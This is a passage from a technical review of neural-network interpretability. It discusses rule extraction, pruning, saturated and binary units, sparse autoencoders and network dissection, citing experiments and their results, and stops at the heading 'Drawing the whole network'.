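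DeepRED, the algorithm used to extract the rules, works backwards from the output. It first builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Each test compares one unit's activation with a threshold. DeepRED turns the tree into rules, then builds a new tree for each condition in those rules to predict from the layer below whether the condition holds. When it reaches the inputs, it substitutes each layer's rules into those of the layer above until the rules predict the output from the inputs alone.

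Errors can build up during substitution, so González and colleagues added a clean-up step. It deletes a rule, drops a condition or merges two rules whenever that makes the rules more accurate. Of the 293 cases they could compare on the full data, the clean-up raised accuracy in 123 and lowered it in 7.

### Pruning made the rules shorter but the units less binary

Networks that lost more weights tended to have less polarised units. The averages in the first and third rows below come from González's figures for the 20 networks. The deviation from centre is the polarisation score described earlier, whose maximum is 1.

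| | No retraining | Pruning | Polarisation, then pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights removed, average | 0% | 91% | 57% |
| Weights removed, range | 0% | 63–98% | 26–83% |
| Deviation from centre, average | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Effect of allowing only zero as a threshold | no significant change in accuracy | clear fall in accuracy | no significant change in accuracy |
| Rules from a quarter of the inputs, compared with a plain decision tree | no significant difference | better on 16 of 20 functions | better on 14 of 19 functions |

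Pruning alone left about 9 percent of the weights, while polarised networks kept about 43 percent. The same pattern appears among the polarised networks, where one with a deviation of 0.98 kept 74 percent of its weights and another with a deviation of 0.77 kept 17 percent.

González and colleagues suggest that pruning concentrates the network's logic in the remaining units, so each has to convey more than one bit, like the small-weight unit that computed OR at one threshold and AND at another. The results fit this explanation. DeepRED reconstructed almost all of the functions with at least 95 percent accuracy under every treatment when it could choose any threshold. Restricting it to a threshold of zero clearly reduced accuracy for the networks that had only been pruned.

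The untreated networks did not have this problem, because their units were polarised enough for a threshold of zero to work about as well as any other. Polarisation therefore seems to have repaired a side effect of pruning rather than a fault in the original networks.

The main benefit of pruning was shorter rules for the hidden layers. Networks that were both polarised and pruned also had shorter rules, which were not significantly more complex than those from pruning alone, even though these networks kept almost five times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of rule length, at least in networks of this size.

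Pruning also helped when DeepRED had only some of the possible inputs. González and colleagues compared its rules with those that C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, produced from the same inputs. DeepRED had an advantage because it also had the activations of a network trained on every input, yet its rules from untreated networks were not significantly better than C4.5's. The dense networks contained the right logic, but DeepRED could not use it until pruning had simplified them.

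The evidence for combining both treatments is weaker. With a quarter of the inputs, rules from the pruned networks were better than those from the untreated networks on 16 of 19 functions. The combined treatment was significantly better than no treatment only with a tenth of the inputs, and then on just one of the two statistical tests. With more of the inputs, the differences mostly disappeared.

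### Runs that failed

González and colleagues stopped any extraction that took more than 24 hours or 5,000 megabytes of memory. For the function with 14 inputs, which has 16,384 possible input patterns, some extractions from the untreated network exceeded the time limit, while those from the retrained versions finished. Some extractions for the parity function also ran out of time, including some from retrained networks.

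DeepRED also failed on a function with twelve inputs, for a reason unrelated to time. With zero as the only threshold, it found no useful split in the polarised and pruned network, so it returned the same answer for every input. This can happen when a unit stays on one side of zero for nearly all inputs. González found that pruning without polarisation gave a similarly uninformative rule for this function.

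The networks also had to be very small for runs to finish within the time limits. Some runs timed out on a function of 14 true-or-false inputs, a tiny problem by the standards of image or language models.

### What the hidden units had learned

González examined one function closely because several versions of the method had recovered it with very different hidden concepts. The function has six inputs and is true either when x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all on, or when x₂ is on and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all off.

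In the untreated network, one hidden unit captured "x₁ and x₃" and another captured the whole second situation. No unit captured x₅. The rules instead used two units with long descriptions, one listing four alternative combinations of inputs and the other listing five. When x₁ and x₃ are on, those nine combinations together are equivalent to "x₅ is on", but a reader would have to work that out.

After polarisation and pruning, each rule for the first hidden layer had only one or two conditions. One unit represented x₅ directly, and others represented "x₁ and x₃", "x₂ and not x₃" and "neither x₀ nor x₄". The full set of rules, from inputs to output, shrank from 43 conditions to 16.

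One unit in the second layer was still not a simple switch. The output was true when this unit was above 0.88 or at or below −0.99, and false in between. Each end of its range stood for a different situation, so reading it as merely on or off would miss half of its role. The network's average deviation was 0.93, but a high average can hide a few units whose exact values still matter.

González also warns that these rules cover only the logic that affects how the network classifies the available examples. The network might contain another feature that rarely matters but causes a bad decision on some unusual input, and the rules would not reveal it. The experiment could partly avoid this problem because the researchers had every possible input, which users of larger networks do not have.

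### What heavy pruning can prevent a network from learning

The 1 percent limit on lost accuracy kept González's networks from being pruned too much. Other designs build in constraints from the start. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues discuss one of these, the ψ network, in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. All its units are sigmoids, and every layer is heavily pruned and has an L1 penalty on its weights, so that a program can write a logical formula for each unit. Barbiero and colleagues argue that these constraints limit what the network can learn and reduce its accuracy enough to make an ordinary decision tree more attractive.

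The ψ network lost fairly little accuracy in its developers' own tests. It was right 89.8 percent of the time when classifying countries as electoral democracies or not, compared with 94.5 percent for an ordinary neural network. It was about one percentage point behind on bird species, less than one point behind on predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover, and slightly ahead on telling odd from even handwritten digits.

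A bigger problem was that the formulas often disagreed with the network they were supposed to explain. Pruned sigmoid units made it possible to write the formulas, but their predictions matched the network's in only 52 to 77 percent of unseen cases, depending on the task. The lowest figure was for the intensive-care patients, where there were only two possible answers.

Barbiero and colleagues instead made only the choice of inputs sparse. Their network takes concepts people already understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, scores each one based on the size of its outgoing weights, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Training penalises the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when one concept has the entire share. Concepts with less than half of the largest share are dropped from the explanation, and a program builds a formula from the remaining concepts and the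 network's outputs.

This network matched the ordinary one on the democracy task, at 94.5 percent, and its formulas agreed with its predictions in 91 percent of unseen cases. On the intensive-care task, agreement was 79 percent. Several parts of the design changed at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out the pruning. Describing the hidden units was one of the original aims, but these formulas only connect the inputs to the output.

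### Filters trained to be on or off

Recent work on images makes a different compromise by extracting rules only from the last stage of the network. These convolutional networks scan an image with many small pattern detectors called filters. Filters in the later layers often respond to objects or parts of objects. A rule-learning program can replace the network's final classifier if each filter's response is first reduced to "on" or "off".

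Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, found that this step caused much of the lost accuracy. With the best earlier method, the original networks averaged 90 percent accuracy and the rules only 78 percent. That method trained a few filters to respond strongly to each class, but left their outputs graded until training ended.

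Padalkar and colleagues moved the binarisation into training. They assign a small number of filters to each class, 5 or 20 in the settings they describe. For every training image, the filters assigned to its class have a target of 1 and all the others have a target of 0. The method measures the overall strength of each filter's response, subtracts a threshold based on that filter's usual strength, and passes the result through a sigmoid. An extra term in the training error, the sparsity loss, penalises the distance between this output and the target. After training, most outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that rounding them changes little.

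The researchers tested five versions on six datasets of indoor and outdoor scenes, with 2 to 10 classes each, and on one dataset of traffic signs, with 43 classes. The table gives averages over all seven datasets.

| Training method | Accuracy of rules | Conditions in the rules | Accuracy of the network | Agreement between rules and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, binarised after training | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
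| Sparsity loss added halfway through | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
| Sparsity loss from the start, most responsive filters assigned | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
| Sparsity loss from the start, random filters assigned | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| Sparsity loss only, random filters assigned | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| Random filters assigned, no threshold subtracted | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

The best version reduced the average drop in accuracy from 12 percentage points to 3 and halved the length of the rules. It assigned filters to classes at random, but did better than the versions that chose filters by how strongly they already responded. Padalkar and colleagues think that the filters that respond most strongly after ordinary training may not be the best ones for the sparsity loss. The rules improved little when the sparsity loss was added only halfway through training.

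The rules were 3 points less accurate than the network on average, but the gap was larger on some tasks. They were slightly more accurate than the network at telling bathrooms from bedrooms, but 10 points less accurate with five kinds of room and 8 points less accurate with ten. On the traffic signs they were only 3 points less accurate, so the gap does not depend simply on the number of classes.

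Without the threshold, accuracy on the traffic signs fell to 17 percent because units could no longer switch off. The strength of a response is never negative, so unless a threshold is subtracted from it, the sigmoid's output cannot fall below 0.5, even for irrelevant filters that should be close to zero.

The version trained only with the sparsity loss produced accurate rules, but they did not explain the network's own classifier, which was untrained and only 26 percent accurate. These rules are best understood as a new classifier built on the filters.

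Even in the best version, the rules leave most of the computation unexplained. In a task with three kinds of room, the main filters responded to toilets and sinks, to beds, and to stoves and cabinets, so the rules used recognisable concepts. But the training targets come from the class labels, which pushes each filter towards detecting a whole class. On the traffic signs, the rules had an average of 43 conditions for 43 classes, about one per class. The rules can be that short because the layers below, which are still dense, have already done most of the classifying.

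## What does saturation add, and does it conflict with sparsity?

Sparsity reduces the number of connections or active units that a person has to explain, while saturation reduces how much there is to explain about each unit. Suppose someone shows that a unit is active exactly when the text is inside a quotation. That description is complete if the unit has only two values, but for a graded unit the person must also explain how strongly it activates or, as Gao and colleagues note, argue that the strength makes no difference.

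Ignoring activation strength can also hide a feature's second meaning. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M. The strongest 70 percent of its activations came from documentation inside Python code, while the weakest came from a wide range of other text. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would call it a code feature.

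### Saturated networks as finite-state machines

The benefit of saturation is clearest in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Each hidden unit receives the current symbol and the layer's previous activations, so the activations serve as the network's memory. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studied what happens to these networks as their weights become very large. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, a later guide by Merrill, defines the saturated network as a limit:

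sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; ρθ) as ρ → ∞

Here f is the network's output on input x, θ is all its weights and biases, and ρ is a number that multiplies each of them. In this limit, every sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1, and every hyperbolic tangent a step from −1 to 1. Merrill sets aside the rare case where a total is exactly zero.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. This one reads a string of zeros and ones and should record whether a one has appeared yet:

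hₜ = tanh(ρ(2xₜ + hₜ₋₁)), starting from h₀ = −1

With ρ = 1, the first 1 in the input raises the activation to 0.76. If only zeros follow, the activation fades to 0.64, then 0.57, and continues towards zero. An explanation of this unit has to cover roughly how long ago the last 1 appeared. With ρ = 10, the first 1 raises the activation to 1, correct to eight decimal places, and it stays there. An explanation then only has to distinguish two states, "no 1 yet" and "at least one 1 so far".

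A layer of k saturated tanh units has at most 2ᵏ states, because each unit is either −1 or 1. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so the layer is a finite-state machine. A table listing the next state for every combination of state and symbol describes it completely. Merrill also proved the converse, that a saturated recurrent network of this simple kind can imitate any finite-state machine. The two therefore recognise exactly the same sets of strings, the regular languages, such as the set of all strings with an even number of a's. The table may still be too long to read, since 20 units allow more than a million states.

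Saturation also removes abilities that depend on graded values. Merrill trained networks with two hidden units on strings of n a's, then n b's, then a c. To predict the c, a network has to count. Two saturated units have at most four states, too few to count the letters in the test strings, where n was at least 2,000. The simple recurrent network predicted the symbols with 100 percent accuracy by using graded activations, but its accuracy fell to 49.9 percent when Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations.

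A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind with gated memory cells that Karpathy and colleagues examined, stayed at 99.9 percent accuracy under the same noise. When an LSTM's gates saturate, each memory cell becomes a counter. At each step, it can keep its total or reset it to zero, and then add 1, subtract 1 or leave it alone. The counter is easy to understand even though it can take many values, not just two. Merrill considers the simple network's way of counting harder to interpret.

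Some networks move towards saturation without being specifically trained to. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, the overall size of the weights in the language model T5 grew roughly with the square root of training time, and the attention patterns of some smaller transformers became almost fully saturated early in training. A saturated attention head can still have a graded output, because if several earlier positions tie for the highest attention score, the head averages their values, and the average can be any fraction.

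### Noise that pushes units to their limits

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) used noise to produce saturation. They trained simple recurrent networks with 20 tanh units on nine regular languages and on adding two numbers in base 2 or base 4. The languages included the set of strings with an even number of a's, the set of strings that start with b and end with a, and the seven Tomita languages, which are a standard set. In the addition tasks, the network received one digit of each number at a time, least significant first, and had to output each digit of the sum.

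They added noise to each unit's total before applying the activation function:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁ ∘ X + b)

W is the weights from the input, U is the weights from the layer's previous activations, and b is the bias. X contains a fresh random number for each unit, with a standard deviation of 1 in most experiments. The symbol ∘ means that each unit's random number multiplies that unit's own previous activation.

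Suppose a unit was fully on at the previous step and its random number is now −1. If its total without noise is 0.5, the noise changes its output from 0.46 to −0.46. If its total without noise is 5, the output changes from 0.9999 to 0.9993. A unit that has to give a reliable signal therefore does best when its total is far out on the flat part of the curve.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández also put an L1 penalty on the weights, which tends to push activations towards zero, where the tanh curve is steepest. Ordinary noise would push the same activations away from zero. Multiplying the noise by the previous activation avoids this conflict, because a unit that the penalty has driven to zero receives no noise, so units could either become inactive or saturate.

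The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on every task. One was trained on the third Tomita language, which excludes strings in which an odd run of b's follows an odd run of a's. It used only 4 of its 20 units. These were always close to −1 or 1, and the other 16 stayed near zero. Four on-or-off units allow 16 patterns, but only 8 occurred, each forming a tight cluster of activations. From any cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. Oliva and Lago-Fernández wrote these transitions out as a table and merged the equivalent states, leaving a five-state machine, the smallest possible for this language. They also recovered the smallest possible machine for every other task.

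The base-4 network used 6 units and had 14 clusters. Only the weights connected to those 6 units differed noticeably from zero, and only one unit had substantial weights leading back into the layer. A network only has to remember whether to carry a 1 between digits, since the largest possible sum is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, or 13 in base 4. Oliva and Lago-Fernández concluded that this one unit presumably stores the carry. The sparse weights made the unit easy to find, and because it was saturated, they had only two values to interpret.

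Critics of earlier work had objected that researchers created such states themselves by cutting a continuous range into pieces. If a network's activations drift slightly at each step, a machine extracted this way may stop matching the network on long inputs. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested for drift with strings of a million characters, after training on strings of at most 100. On the two languages for which they show results, the noise-trained networks stayed at 100 percent accuracy. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 characters on the third Tomita language, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a. When the researchers pushed activations out of their clusters, the activations returned within a few steps.

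In these networks, saturation and sparsity worked together, but in González's logic networks, pruning made the remaining units less polarised. Finite-state tasks are also the most favourable case for saturation, because a correct solution never needs a graded value. A solution to Merrill's counting task does need graded values, and similar noise can ruin it.

### Why saturated units are hard to train

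Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error. For an early layer, the training algorithm calculates this by multiplying the slopes of the units between that layer and the output. The slope of a sigmoid unit with activation a is a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.99. The product for three units at 0.99 is about one millionth, roughly 16,000 times smaller than for three units at 0.5.

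A small slope does little harm if a unit is already right, but a unit that is fully on when it should be off receives almost no correction. A true on-or-off unit is worse, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

One way around this is to begin with graded units and saturate them gradually. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, did this in image classifiers. Each unit output ky + 0.5, clipped to the range 0 to 1, where y is the unit's total. A larger k makes the ramp between 0 and 1 steeper, so more activations land at 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues added −log|k| to the training error to favour steeper ramps. They kept this term weak until the network was accurate, then strengthened it, and finally replaced each ramp with a step.

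Binarising only the last hidden layer barely reduced accuracy, while binarising every layer reduced it more, as the table shows. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs. In the ImageNet figures, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Data set | Ordinary network | All layers on-or-off | All layers on-or-off, twice as wide |
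|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | 78.4% | 68.9% | 74.2% |

Thresholding every layer of an ordinary network after training gave only 18 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Padalkar and colleagues later found the same advantage in binarising filters during training. Doubling the width recovered much of the lost accuracy, as one would expect if each on-or-off unit conveys less information than a graded one.

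The units that Wu and colleagues produced were saturated but not sparse. In the last hidden layer of the ImageNet network, 42 percent of activations were 1 and 58 percent were 0, whereas the ordinary network's activations were mostly zero. Some units were easy to describe, such as one that separated animals from manufactured objects and another that separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Others followed no obvious category, though one of these turned out to respond to wing-like shapes, including butterfly wings, sailboats and mountains. Saturation made it clear which images turned a unit on, but a person still had to work out what those images had in common.

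Another way to train on-or-off units is to compute the output with the step function but compute the slopes as if it were a sigmoid. This gives training a direction to follow, though only an approximately correct one, and the method can be fragile. When Quirke and colleagues used a version of it to train their binary autoencoders with Adam, a standard optimiser, nearly all the features went unused, and they had to switch to a different optimiser.

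### Sparse features restricted to 0 and 1

Quirke and colleagues asked whether sparse features become easier to interpret when they can no longer vary in strength. Their standard sparse autoencoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The binary version also replaces each positive score it keeps with 1. They made the same change to transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a model component's output from its input. Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output.

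A language model read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. A language model then used the explanation to judge 100 further passages, half of which activated the feature. In one version of the test, it had to say whether a highlighted word activated the feature. The feature's score was the F1 score described earlier.

Quirke and colleagues found that binary features scored at least as well as graded ones on SmolLM2-135M, in every layer and at every value of k they tried. In a separate test of how well a simple classifier could detect known concepts from a few features, binary features did better in three of the four layers. However, the binary versions reproduced the model's activations less accurately, and inserting their reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions more.

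The binary dictionaries also contained more features that fired extremely often, and these tended to be hard to interpret. One had no discernible meaning and fired on more than half of all tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. No graded feature in the same layer fired on more than 10 percent.

The side effect changes the result, because a plain average gives a feature that fires on half the text the same weight as one that fires once in a million tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by how often the feature fired, binary features often did worse than graded ones. The weighted score is more relevant for explaining what is active on a typical token, while the plain average suits searching a dictionary for readable features.

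Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once stored in weak activations had moved into the high-frequency features. If so, binarisation relocated the unreadable part rather than removing it. They "cannot recommend" binary features for most purposes and suggest some mixing of meanings may be unavoidable. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, binary features did better on all four scores, including the weighted version of the highlighted-word test (0.80 to 0.66). This was a single training run, so it is weak evidence that the problem shrinks in larger models.

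The scores can be too high. One binary feature, explained as "the verb 'search' or its variants", had a perfect score but did not activate on several uses of those words. The score did not reflect this because the non-activating passages in the test were random and rarely mentioned searching.

Binarisation may not make the high-frequency features inevitable. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalise the entropy of each feature over a batch of 512 examples, and any tendency of features to switch on together, instead of fixing the number of active features per token. They report no features that are active across most inputs. This result may partly reflect their definition of "active", since they rank features by how far each is from its own average, and an always-on feature never departs from its average.

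In one layer of the language model Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues' method found 3,882 features with at least some interpretability, compared with 2,540 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder that keeps the top k features. But its average score was lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.44. They attribute the lower score to complex features that are hard to put into words.

They also suggest their method splits continuous properties, such as colour, into several on-or-off features. Each of these features is simpler, but it takes more of them to describe the same activations. To test this trade-off, they combined features in groups of four, so each group could take 16 values. Reconstruction error fell by 40 percent, and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841.

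### Can sparse circuits run on two-valued nodes?

Gao and colleagues tested directly whether the nodes in the circuits of their weight-sparse transformers need graded values. For each model and task, the test works as follows:

1. Prune the model to a small circuit that performs the task, using the same target error for every model.
2. Choose two values for each node. To do this, try thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activations. For each threshold, take the average activation below it (ℓ) and above it (r), and keep the pair that harms performance least.
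3. Give the node a new activation function, controlled by a number t. At t = 1 the node keeps its original value. At t = 0 it outputs ℓ if its original value is below the midpoint (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise. In between, the function blends the original value with a smooth step.
4. Train while lowering t from 1 to 0 according to t = (1 − p)⁵, where p is the share of training completed. Halfway through, t is already down to 0.03.
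5. Measure the error on the task now that every node has only two values, and average it over all tasks.

The two values can be different for every node, and neither has to be zero, so the test checks only whether two levels are enough. They were often enough, but the results depended on the model's size as well as its sparsity.

| Change to the model | Circuits | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | smaller | generally easier to binarise |
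| Same number of weights in total, fewer nonzero | smaller | generally harder to binarise |

Weight sparsity and saturation conflict in the second row. Removing weights from a model of fixed size leaves fewer connections to trace, but the remaining nodes are more likely to depend on exact strengths. González's pruned networks showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

Both changes in the table lower the proportion of nonzero weights, but they affect binarisation in opposite ways, so the proportion of zeros cannot explain why nodes are hard to binarise. A likelier explanation is that each remaining unit has to convey more than one bit, as González and colleagues suggested for their networks. Adding weights while keeping the nonzero count fixed makes the model wider, which provides more nodes to share the information, whereas removing nonzero weights from a model of fixed size adds no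 nodes. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that doubling their networks' width recovered accuracy.

The evidence for the conflict is fairly weak. Gao and colleagues call the result "very noisy" and describe only general trends. They also averaged over all tasks, so a few tasks that need graded values could account for much of the difference between models.

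Some nodes that failed the test were still easy to understand. In the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, one node has three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a single list and inside a list within a list. A node with only two levels couldn't distinguish all three. Two separate on-or-off nodes, "inside a list" and "inside a nested list", could replace it, but they would add a node and more connections to the circuit. The circuit already converts the depth signal to an on-or-off value in a later attention head, which compares the signal with a threshold and responds only inside nested lists. This happens at the point where the model selects between one closing bracket and two.

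*CSP-Atlas* (2026) uses a simpler kind of binarisation on a sparse Python model that OpenAI released. It records only whether each unit's output passes a threshold, on the grounds that most outputs are exactly zero on any given input, so the threshold reflects a real gap between active and inactive units. That is a good reason to trust the record of when a unit is active, but it does not show that how strongly the unit is active is irrelevant. For example, if a unit's output differed between a single list and a nested one, a threshold just above zero would still record both as "on".

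Gao and colleagues also found attention channels whose values grow steadily as the text goes on. A head compares these channels across positions, and the larger values make it attend more to recent tokens. A single threshold could not replace such a channel. Most of their models take up to 256 tokens at a time, so eight on-or-off units could label every position with a binary number, but a reader would then have to decode eight switching patterns instead of one value that rises with position.

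## Does pruning a trained network make it easier to read?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possible effects of pruning on interpretability. Pruning might help, because surplus weights hide a simpler function. It might hurt, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its concepts into forms that people no longer recognise. Or it might make no difference until the network starts to lose accuracy.

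González's results on logic networks support the first answer, since pruning shortened the rules for their hidden units. But those networks were tiny, and González knew the right formula in advance. Networks that classify photographs have thousands of units and no known formula, and most tests on them have given results closest to the third answer.

### Units that match a concept

Frankle and Bau relied on network dissection, a method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017). It treats every unit in an image network as a possible detector and looks for the concept it detects best:

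1. Run the network on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. For each unit, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across all the images.
3. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds that threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the pixels that carry each label. The score is the number of pixels in both, divided by the number in either, over the whole collection.

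A unit that marks all the cats and nothing else scores 1 for "cat". Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and Frankle and Bau used 0.05. Both thresholds are low. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, a unit passes when they overlap by only about a tenth of that area.

Many of the labels still made sense to people. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in one network. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

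Bau and colleagues also showed that accuracy does not guarantee readable units. When they randomly rotated the activations of one layer's 256 units, which loses no information and need not affect accuracy, the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80 percent. Pruning could therefore change how many units match a concept without changing accuracy, or the reverse.

Frankle and Bau looked for such a change in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They used magnitude pruning, removing the smallest fifth of the remaining weights in each round. They then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again, so it could learn new representations. They removed no units, so the pruned network could have as many detectors as the original.

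Accuracy matched the original network's until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. Over the same range, the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers held steady, as did the number of different concepts they detected. With fewer weights, both counts declined gradually along with accuracy. Three networks with different random starting weights all behaved this way, and pruning brought no improvement in any of them.

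The total stayed steady even though some of the individual units changed. After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their meaning. Someone who had labelled the dense network's units would have to check the labels again after pruning.

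The surplus weights may have made so little difference partly because much of a large network is redundant rather than confusing. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, found that wider networks develop many units that a researcher can remove with little effect on the output, and others whose activity is just a combination of other units' activity. If a network has a spare copy of a cat detector, for example, removing the copy's connections doesn't make any other unit easier to label.

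Another limitation of network dissection is that it examines what activates each unit but not the connections between units, which are what pruning removes. A heavily pruned network could be much easier to trace from input to output than the original and still get the same score.

### Units whose response an observer can predict

Some readable units match no label in Broden, so another test is whether an observer can predict a unit's response to new images from examples. In these experiments, a person sees images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it more.

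Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the person with a program that judges how similar two images look. The program's chance of choosing correctly is:

p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly. The function s is the average similarity between an image and a set of examples, σ is the sigmoid, and α is a constant that calibrates the scores to human ones. Averaging p over 20 such choices gives the unit's Machine Interpretability Score, which other researchers call the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

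The score correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allowed. Zimmermann and colleagues then scored 835 image models and found that more accurate ones tended to have less interpretable units.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, applied the score to GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They pruned it in three ways, by removing scattered weights, whole filters or input channels. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the score was 0.092, which they did not consider significant. The result agrees with Frankle and Bau's, although the network, the pruning methods and the measure were all different.

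Von Rad and Seuffert had doubts about the score itself. Some of the networks they pruned without retraining classified only about 0.1 percent of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, yet scored highly. They point out that both results can hold, since a unit that responds to the colour red is easy to predict even in a network that can recognise nothing. The low scores in the output layer were more puzzling, because each unit there stands for a known class and should be easy to predict. A network's accuracy on a class had almost no correlation with the score of that class's unit. A score that stays flat under pruning is therefore weak evidence that readability stayed the same.

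### Retraining changes the units too

Pruning usually comes with retraining, so it is hard to tell which one changed the units. Li, Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields*, faced this problem in networks that classify text. For each unit in the top hidden layer, they found the ten words most strongly correlated with its activation, then used a separate model of word meanings to measure how similar those words were. A unit that responds to "tylenol", "diabetic" and "kidneys" scores higher than one that responds to unrelated words.

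| Data set | Dense network | Pruned and retrained | Sparse from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.1117 | 0.1002 | 0.1176 |
| DBPedia articles | 0.0497 | 0.0553 | 0.0577 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.1632 | 0.1553 | 0.1754 |
| AG's News | 0.0595 | 0.0561 | 0.0527 |

The pruned networks scored lower than the dense ones on three of the four data sets. Li, Chen and Zhang concluded that retraining after pruning makes units less interpretable. But they did not score the pruned networks before retraining, or a dense network given the same extra training, so pruning itself could equally be responsible. The differences are also small, and the table has no margins of error. The last column shows scores for networks that connect each unit mainly to groups of related words, a structure chosen before the final training.

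In language models, researchers more often study the features of a sparse autoencoder than single units. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three small language models without retraining them. They trained autoencoders on each model before and after pruning, and looked for pairs of features that pointed in nearly the same direction. Their better pruning method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, 71 percent of the original features still had a match.

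Rare features survived more often than common ones. In the same model, 91 percent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 23 percent of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many other features share, which makes them more vulnerable.

The way autoencoders learn could also produce this pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared only 1 to 4 percent of their features. Borobia and colleagues take the much higher match between dense and pruned models as evidence that features survive pruning, but they used a single random seed as the reference for those comparisons. If the autoencoders for the dense and pruned models began with the same random features, a rarely active feature would receive few updates and might stay close to its starting point in both. It would then appear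 to survive regardless of how pruning changed the model.

Surviving features were also no more important than the others, since deleting one of the best-matched features changed the model's output about as much as deleting one of the worst-matched. An autoencoder can also describe a model's activations well when the model no longer works. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, an existing autoencoder for the model left only 2.4 percent of the variation in activations unexplained, but the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, had risen from 64 to about 34,000.

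### Maps of what the network looks at

The best evidence that light pruning can help comes from attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's decision. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the highlighting fell inside the object's outline. They found "sweet spots" where both this score and accuracy improved, at 15 percent sparsity for the small classifier ResNet18 and 25.8 percent for ResNet50. A vision transformer, ViT-B-32, had no sweet spot, and its scores on one type of map generally got worse as pruning increased.

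These gains occurred after pruning only a small share of the weights, and each pruned network had also received further training that the original had not. The measure also mixes what a network relies on with how easy its decisions are to explain. If a network recognises fish by the water around them, a perfectly accurate map will highlight the water and score badly. A higher score may therefore mean only that the network relies more on the object.

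Heavier pruning can damage a network's representations without lowering its accuracy. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that a suitable amount of pruning brought a network's attention closer to that of people, but that aggressive pruning merged dissimilar visual patterns into the same concept while accuracy held up. Frankle and Bau found no such damage as long as accuracy held up. However, their method counted the concepts that single units matched, so it might not detect a blurred boundary between two groups of images.

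### Drawing the whole network

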